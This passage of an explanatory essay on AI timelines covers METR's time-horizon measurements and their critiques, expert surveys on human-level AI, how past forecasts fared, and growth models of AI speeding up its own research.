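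They expected science to slow down instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that researchers who go deeper into a natural system need "more and more specialized knowledge" to describe it. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. On this view, progress in understanding the brain gets harder with each discovery, and a curve for the price of transistors can't be used to measure how much harder.

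Kurzweil replied within days in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He pointed out that the human genome, after compression, holds about 50 million bytes of information, and estimated that about half of it describes the brain. The design can't be more complex than its instructions, so the brain must contain a lot of repetition. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. On one benchmark planning problem, computers became 43 million times faster in fifteen years, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from better processors and 43,000 from better algorithms.

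The genome argument is weaker than it sounds, because a short genome can still be very hard to understand, particularly when a living cell has to carry out its instructions. The figures for algorithms are better evidence, but they cover one well-defined problem, which is a long way from general intelligence. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, made what now looks like the better reply. He questioned the premise that people must understand a mind before they can build one, arguing that scanning allows them to simulate systems they don't understand.

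Cannon was right about the premise, although nobody has simulated a human brain from a scan. Developers made today's leading models by training large neural networks on text, code and practice problems, and they understand only some of what happens inside them. This was the third route, building something from scratch, which neither side of the debate had considered very important. Allen and Greaves were wrong about what the software would require. Kurzweil expected it to come from a different source, though his date may turn out to be close.

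### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, introduced the time-horizon series in March 2025. The series measures what AI models can do, so Allen and Greaves's objection to measuring only hardware does not apply to it. The name "time horizon" is a little misleading, because the hours are how long people take to do the tasks. When models succeed at a task, they usually finish it much faster.

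Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and AI research. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another takes a person just under an hour and involves writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. A third, which takes a person eight hours, is to make a piece of financial software run thirty times faster.

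METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. For every model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

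$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. (This is also a logistic curve, but it describes success at different task lengths and implies no ceiling on progress.) The length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. With a factor of five, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour ones.

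The final step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds, to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of its results and a later one reported in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

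| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The ranges widen because METR is running out of hard tasks. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On those with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours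 in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months. The 3.6-month and 4.2-month figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them isn't surprising.

Ajeya Cotra's experience shows how easy it is to read too much into one measurement. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she decided her forecast had been much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though METR again measured it on different tasks.

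### Which tasks the trend describes

The measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for largely the same models. Its estimate of the task length that one version of GPT-4 could handle fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the lengths of the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the recent acceleration could be partly an artefact of that error.

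Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the slope of METR's trend less than its individual points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. If it had, that would affect the slope.

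Even if task times were measured perfectly, equal steps on the chart needn't be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI from the pattern of successes and failures. Tasks that take people two to thirty minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. They don't dispute the exponential trend so far, but they see no reason why human time should keep the same relationship to difficulty on tasks longer than those METR had already tested.

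METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to work outside software, including self-driving and using a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If the horizon for visual tasks doubled every 3.6 months, a hundredfold gap would amount to a delay of about two years. That assumption is very uncertain, since the trend in one kind of work doesn't guarantee the trend in another.

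A more serious limitation is that METR's original tasks can all be scored automatically, and AI companies can train models directly on such tasks. Most jobs also involve other people, unclear goals and results that take months to judge. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for this "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. They also tested models on real tasks from work on METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on these than the staff who maintained the software, and the models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A time horizon therefore compares AI with a skilled newcomer rather than with someone who knows the work.

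METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a large part of AI research, so these results matter for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher.

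Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the METR trend badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how models perform inside the two companies. His extrapolation of the trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

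Naam's comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. METR's figure of 27 hours, from two months later, is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter, it would be a little over five hours, and the gap with OpenAI's figure would be about 27-fold rather than 133-fold. That is still large, though some of it may come from tasks that were impossible for anyone, a criticism that Naam discusses. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied, which is more worrying for anyone extending the METR curve. The record covers only five months at one company, but it comes from the kind of work that AI would have to take over.

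### Turning a horizon into a date

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as their threshold. New employees often become useful after about a month, and an AI that could do a month's work might write large programs or make scientific discoveries. Their central estimate for reaching the threshold was mid-2029. If the length of task a model can do starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027. With the old doubling time of seven months, it would take until about June 2028. Raising the threshold to a working year of 2,000 hours adds about thirteen months at the faster rate.

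Changing the threshold moves these dates fairly little, but nobody has shown that any of the thresholds marks the automation of research, let alone of all work. One of the main contributors to the series makes this point in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026). METR has no tasks that involve working with a person over time, so it can't tell whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. Some work also requires success rates of 98% or more. To measure a horizon at 99%, METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length, more than the 228 in its whole suite.

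The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits to the data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. METR rejected a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing and small changes in early data lead to very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out, as the numerical example above shows. Since then the doubling time has roughly halved, from seven months to 3.6. That could be a single jump to a faster exponential, or the start of growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

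An AI that could do every task people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth would never reach infinity, so METR acknowledges a good argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Forecasts are sensitive to how much faster it grows. In the AI Futures Project's model, which takes time horizons as an input, changing only the parameter that controls how the doubling time shrinks can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

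## Surveys of experts, and how earlier forecasts turned out

A trend in computing prices or time horizons gives a date only after someone has chosen a threshold. Surveys avoid this step by asking AI researchers when they expect a milestone. Researchers can allow for obstacles that no single curve captures, but the resulting date also depends on how the organisers word the question and combine the answers. Enough forecast dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events, and most of the recent forecasts of AI's abilities predicted slower progress than occurred.

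### How answers become a date

Each respondent to AI Impacts' surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Half of the respondents receive fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half receive fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached within each.

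Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three answers. Its density is

$$f(t) \propto t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}$$

where $t$ is the number of years after the survey, and $k$ and $\theta$ set the curve's shape and scale. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to the milestone arriving within $t$ years, the combined forecast of $n$ respondents is

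$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%.

Suppose three people each give a milestone a 50% chance of happening, within 10, 20 and 200 years respectively, and each thinks the yearly chance stays constant until it happens (a gamma distribution with $k = 1$). The average of their forecasts reaches 10% after about 3 years, 50% after 25 and 90% after nearly 350. Most of the early probability comes from the first person, and the 90% date depends almost entirely on the third. Similarly, the 2023 survey's 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 could come mostly from a minority who expected it very soon, and needn't reflect what a typical researcher thought.

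In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyses the data and points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. In the example above, using the median probability in each year instead of the mean would bring the 90% date forward from nearly 350 years away to 66. The 50% date would barely change, which is one reason to pay more attention to it than to the dates at either end.

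### The surveys since 2009

By January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. In one of the earliest, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 experts at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people trying to build general intelligence. Most of the experts expected human-level AI within a few decades. The sample was small, and people who attend such a conference presumably think the goal is achievable.

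The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They used a less demanding standard than AI Impacts later did, since a machine only had to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The table compares their result with those of the three AI Impacts surveys, which also asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL).

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
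| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In surveys of AI researchers, the expected date of human-level AI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If researchers always thought it was twenty years away, as people often joke, the date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the last two surveys. AI Impacts also widened the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but researchers from the four new venues held similar views, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

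AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers, and published the results in September 2026. By then, AI had already progressed faster than at least one of the survey's forecasts.

### Why similar questions get different dates

HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same achievement, yet researchers have put FAOL more than sixty years later in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The order of the questions may be one cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all of them. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption,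 and that assumption may also have made the HLMI date earlier.

AI Impacts could test the first explanation by asking some respondents about those jobs before asking about HLMI. Until someone does, neither 2047 nor 2116 is very reliable as an absolute date. The gap between them is five times the change in the HLMI date after a year of unusually fast progress.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of its methods, emphasises that the questions have hardly changed between surveys, so the organisation can still measure how opinion moves. This is a fair defence, but between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Only the shift after 2022 appears in both series.

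Asking for probabilities instead of years also produces a later date. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put even odds on HLMI within 17 years, or by about 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put even odds on it within 34 years, or by about 2057. Respondents with settled opinions should give consistent answers in either format, so many evidently formed their opinions while answering. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The forecasts still became shorter between 2022 and 2023, since even the 34-year figure is below the 37 years that both groups together gave in 2022.

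Grace and colleagues tried a third method, which doesn't require anyone to predict a date. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, around 2042. That date may be too late, because 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their career and only 17% said the opposite. It may also be too early, because HLMI requires much more than human-level performance in one area.

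AI Impacts also asked respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and progress becomes over ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents' median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Many of these researchers seem to find the argument plausible without expecting an intelligence explosion soon after HLMI.

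### Who gives the answers

A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), which presented the 2023 results, objected to the 15% response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about AI and may have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts had looked up demographic details for many of the people who didn't reply, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This check is useful, but it can't show whether people who replied held different views from people with the same career and background who didn't.

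Nonresponse could have a large effect on the forecast. Respondents gave HLMI by 2047 an average probability of 50%. If the 85% who did not reply would have averaged 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 33%, and it would not reach 50% until well after 2047. Nobody knows whether the researchers who did not reply were more sceptical. They could equally have been busy people at leading companies who expected faster progress.

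In all three AI Impacts surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, so different evidence probably doesn't explain the gap.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

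The gap between staff at a leading AI company and the public is wider still. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and staff at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mostly the same questions. Of those who answered, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

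The two groups had similar opinions of what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They therefore disagree mainly about the rate of progress. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August 2026, while Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know" to each question, and the published percentages leave them out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the poll in September, the share had risen to 44%.

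Anthropic's staff work with the newest models every day, which should make them better informed. They also chose to join a company that expects rapid progress, and many would gain financially from it. The survey doesn't show how much their answers reflect knowledge and how much they reflect enthusiasm, but the record of past forecasts can help.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks experts every month for forecasts precise enough to check later against what happened. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, chose 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, about four times the level at the time of the forecast. That would be a large change, but far smaller than the heads of AI companies predict.

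LEAP asked its panel members to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, which is a different measure. If every member were sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and the rest a slower one, the average would be 23% even though no one expected the panel as a whole to favour the rapid scenario. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected its wording.

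### The record so far

Early predictions of a singularity did badly. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge's predicted range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead. A forecast of that length is convenient for the person making it, because the date is close enough to attract interest but few people will remember to check it.

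Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to judge. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of progress with what different groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to eighteen months.

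| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: \$90 billion by the end of 2026 | \$100 billion by July 2026 |

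Todd made the forecasts in the first two rows as a member of LEAP, and most other people's forecasts were lower. He gives two reasons for his mistakes: he assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its old pace, and he misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that seems stuck near the bottom may be improving quickly.

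Most of these forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Their forecasts were too slow mostly about what AI can do and how much its developers earn.

Company leaders' forecasts look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions. By September 2026, it had graded five of the eleven forecasts it tracks. Only one was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The incorrect ones include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then.

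The Ledger and Todd disagree partly because they score predictions differently. The Ledger marks a prediction as missed if it doesn't come true by its deadline, whereas Todd treats one that comes true a few months late as nearly right. Todd's approach suits someone trying to estimate a date, since it measures the size of the error. But the Ledger is a useful corrective, because some of these predictions were far off. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and five years after that deadline it still hasn't. The Ledger also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five cases are too few to say much about company leaders in general.

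Two of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario have graded it in more detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario for each measurable prediction. They estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised this to roughly 75% after more data arrived in July 2026.

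The results behind that average varied widely. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly above the predicted \$18 billion. Progress on time horizons was on schedule compared with a central run of the scenario's original model, but it was only two-thirds as fast as the published graph showed, and that graph contained an error.

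The mean also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging them, which gave a mean of about 65% in February. If they had weighted each prediction equally, it would have been 75%. They explain their choice and publish their data, which makes it easier to trust the grades they gave themselves.

The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI advance from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, a shorter delay than the percentage may suggest. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. These dates assume that the scenario is wrong only about the pace. The 2025 grades are weak evidence for that, because the scenario's most dramatic claims concern AI speeding up its own development, which had hardly begun.

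AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, in which forecasters also erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, against an actual 81%, but expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Overall, progress in 2025 and 2026 fell between what most experts expected and the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

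### A famous mathematics problem, 28 years early

The largest known error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd reports that the median estimate in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem of this kind until about 2054.

LEAP's experts were less pessimistic. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

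Todd credits AI with solving one of the seven problems in September 2026. Another is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Because of that guidance, the proof fits LEAP's wording more clearly than it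 fits a question about what AI can do alone.

A median of 2054 means a 50% chance of an earlier solution, so an early proof doesn't by itself show that the forecast was unreasonable. But if the chance was the same every year, the forecast gave only about a 4% chance of a solution by November 2026. The forecast was off by slightly more under AI Impacts' definition, because a task counts as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to, and that must have been true before anyone released a proof.

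LEAP members who gave high probabilities often cited a statement from January 2025 by the head of Google DeepMind, who said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem. Those who gave low probabilities tended not to mention it, or dismissed it as corporate publicity. The statement was a good clue, and the sceptics discounted it too heavily, though it is sensible to be suspicious of a company's claims about its own products.

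### Whether errors on near milestones carry over to HLMI

The size of the error in the mathematics forecast clearly doesn't apply to everything else, including the HLMI date. Researchers expected a Millennium-type solution in about 29 years and it took less than two, so they overestimated the wait roughly fifteenfold. In October 2023 they expected HLMI in 24 years. If they had overestimated that wait by the same factor, HLMI would have arrived in the spring of 2025, and it didn't.

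One reason is that HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. AI Impacts' list of milestones includes both wiring a house and solving a Millennium problem, and success in pure mathematics does little to help predict when a robot will be able to wire a house. Mathematics also suits current training methods, because a computer can check answers and a model can practise on millions of problems.

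Scoring long-range forecasts today also makes forecasters seem more prone to predicting late dates than they are, because many forecasts can already be shown to be too late and hardly any too early. A forecast for 2054 is shown to be too late if the event happens in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054 has passed. Most of Todd's examples avoid this problem because they concern the end of 2025 or 2026, when both kinds of error would soon be visible. They are therefore better evidence of a general bias than the Millennium problem, even though the error there was far more striking.

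Researchers' revisions suggest that they don't derive their HLMI dates from their forecasts for individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, they brought forward their forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys by an average of one year, but brought HLMI forward by 13 years and FAOL by 48. News about AI seems to change their general sense of how far away human-level machines are much more than their estimates for particular skills. If so, another year of surprises could move the HLMI date by a decade or more without anyone having learned much about the hardest tasks.

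Still, the HLMI date of 2047 from researchers surveyed in 2023 is probably too late, though the record doesn't show by how many years. They couldn't have known about the faster trend after 2024, and Todd underestimated progress partly because he expected that trend to fade. These errors matter more for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, which would need mathematics and programming but not physical skills such as wiring a house. Forecasters have recently been most wrong about mathematics and programming. But such a system would also need to judge which experiments are worth running, and the tests on which forecasters underestimated AI hardly measure that.

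## Models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

A superhuman AI researcher matters more than most milestones because it could help build its own successor. AI doing the research that produces better AI is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion. Better AI can do more research, but an explosion isn't guaranteed because people tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more research than the last. For decades, forecasters could only guess at the balance between these two effects. In 2026, researchers published an estimate of the speed-up inside one leading AI company and experiments in which AI agents tried to do research alone.

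### When research feeds on itself

Economists who study growth use a simple model of research that also suits AI. Let $A$ be the level of a company's AI software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let $R$ be its research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda = 1$, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is two thirds, every doubling of $A$ cuts a fixed team's pace by 37%.

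Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that $R$ rises in proportion to $A$ because better software gives the company more or better AI researchers on the same computers. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This is Ord's hyperbolic equation with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The table shows how long successive doublings of $A$ take in two cases, assuming the first takes a year.

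| Doubling | λ = 1, β = 0.67 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.5 months | 13.8 months |
| 3rd | 7.6 months | 15.8 months |
| 5th | 4.8 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th | 1.5 months | 41.8 months |
| All doublings together | About 58 months | No limit |

AI does all the research in both cases. In the first, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into less than five years. In the second, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, so the software never stops improving, but there is no explosion.

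These exponents are illustrative rather than measured, and small changes to them can greatly change how far away the limit is. In the first case, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.7 keeps it just above $\beta$ but moves the limit from less than five years away to more than forty.

A common objection is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't produce chips. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour $L$ and computing power $C$, so that $R = L^{1/2}C^{1/2}$. If only labour rises with $A$, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda/2-\beta}$, and growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is more than twice $\beta$. The first case no longer meets this condition, and each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last. But cleverer researchers might choose better experiments, and more efficient software might reduce the computing power each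 experiment needs.

Companies also keep buying chips, which allows a speed-up without an explosion. Suppose a company's human staff and computing power both double every year. With the exponents from the first case, its software doubles every eight months. If AI labour that rises with $A$ then replaces the human staff, and computing power still doubles every year, the software's doubling time settles at four months, so progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that pace. Evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research therefore isn't enough to show that an explosion has begun, because the speed-up would also have to keep growing.

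### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model is a much more detailed version of this loop. The speed of software progress depends on human and AI coders, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better software and larger training runs produce more capable AI, which then does more of the coding and develops better taste. The main milestones are the Automated Coder, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

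The forecasters have to decide how capable an Automated Coder would be, and they first used time horizons to do this. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. They prefer uplift because it is clearer what level of uplift an Automated Coder would need.

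The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means that AI doesn't help. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

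The current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated the uplift at 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

Staff surveys are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on such a survey, and criticised its sample size, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. Earlier METR research had also shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Lifland and colleagues reply that a steady exaggeration would distort the trend in the speedup less than its level. That is true, but the exaggeration may not be steady if staff grow more enthusiastic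 with each new model.

The time-horizon method needs a different judgement, about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's post launching the model, Kokotajlo defended the view that it will with a toy model. An AI starts a task ahead of a person but makes slower progress per hour, and the time horizon is how long the person takes to catch up. If the AI's lead is one unit and the person gains one unit an hour on it, the horizon is one hour. If the person gains only a tenth of a unit an hour, the horizon is ten hours, and once the AI works as fast as the person, it is infinite.

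A reader with a physics background objected that people and AI both make less progress the longer they work on something. The reader also argued that an AI that could do a decade of one person's work would already be superhuman, so an infinite horizon was unnecessary. Kokotajlo answered that the toy model still works with curves that flatten, but agreed that an exponential trend with a lower threshold was a reasonable alternative. There isn't yet enough data to tell whether the toy model or the exponential trend is right.

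### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, except for November 2026, when the group gave only a likely year.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
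| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year. Their medians were later because they also gave some probability to much longer timelines.

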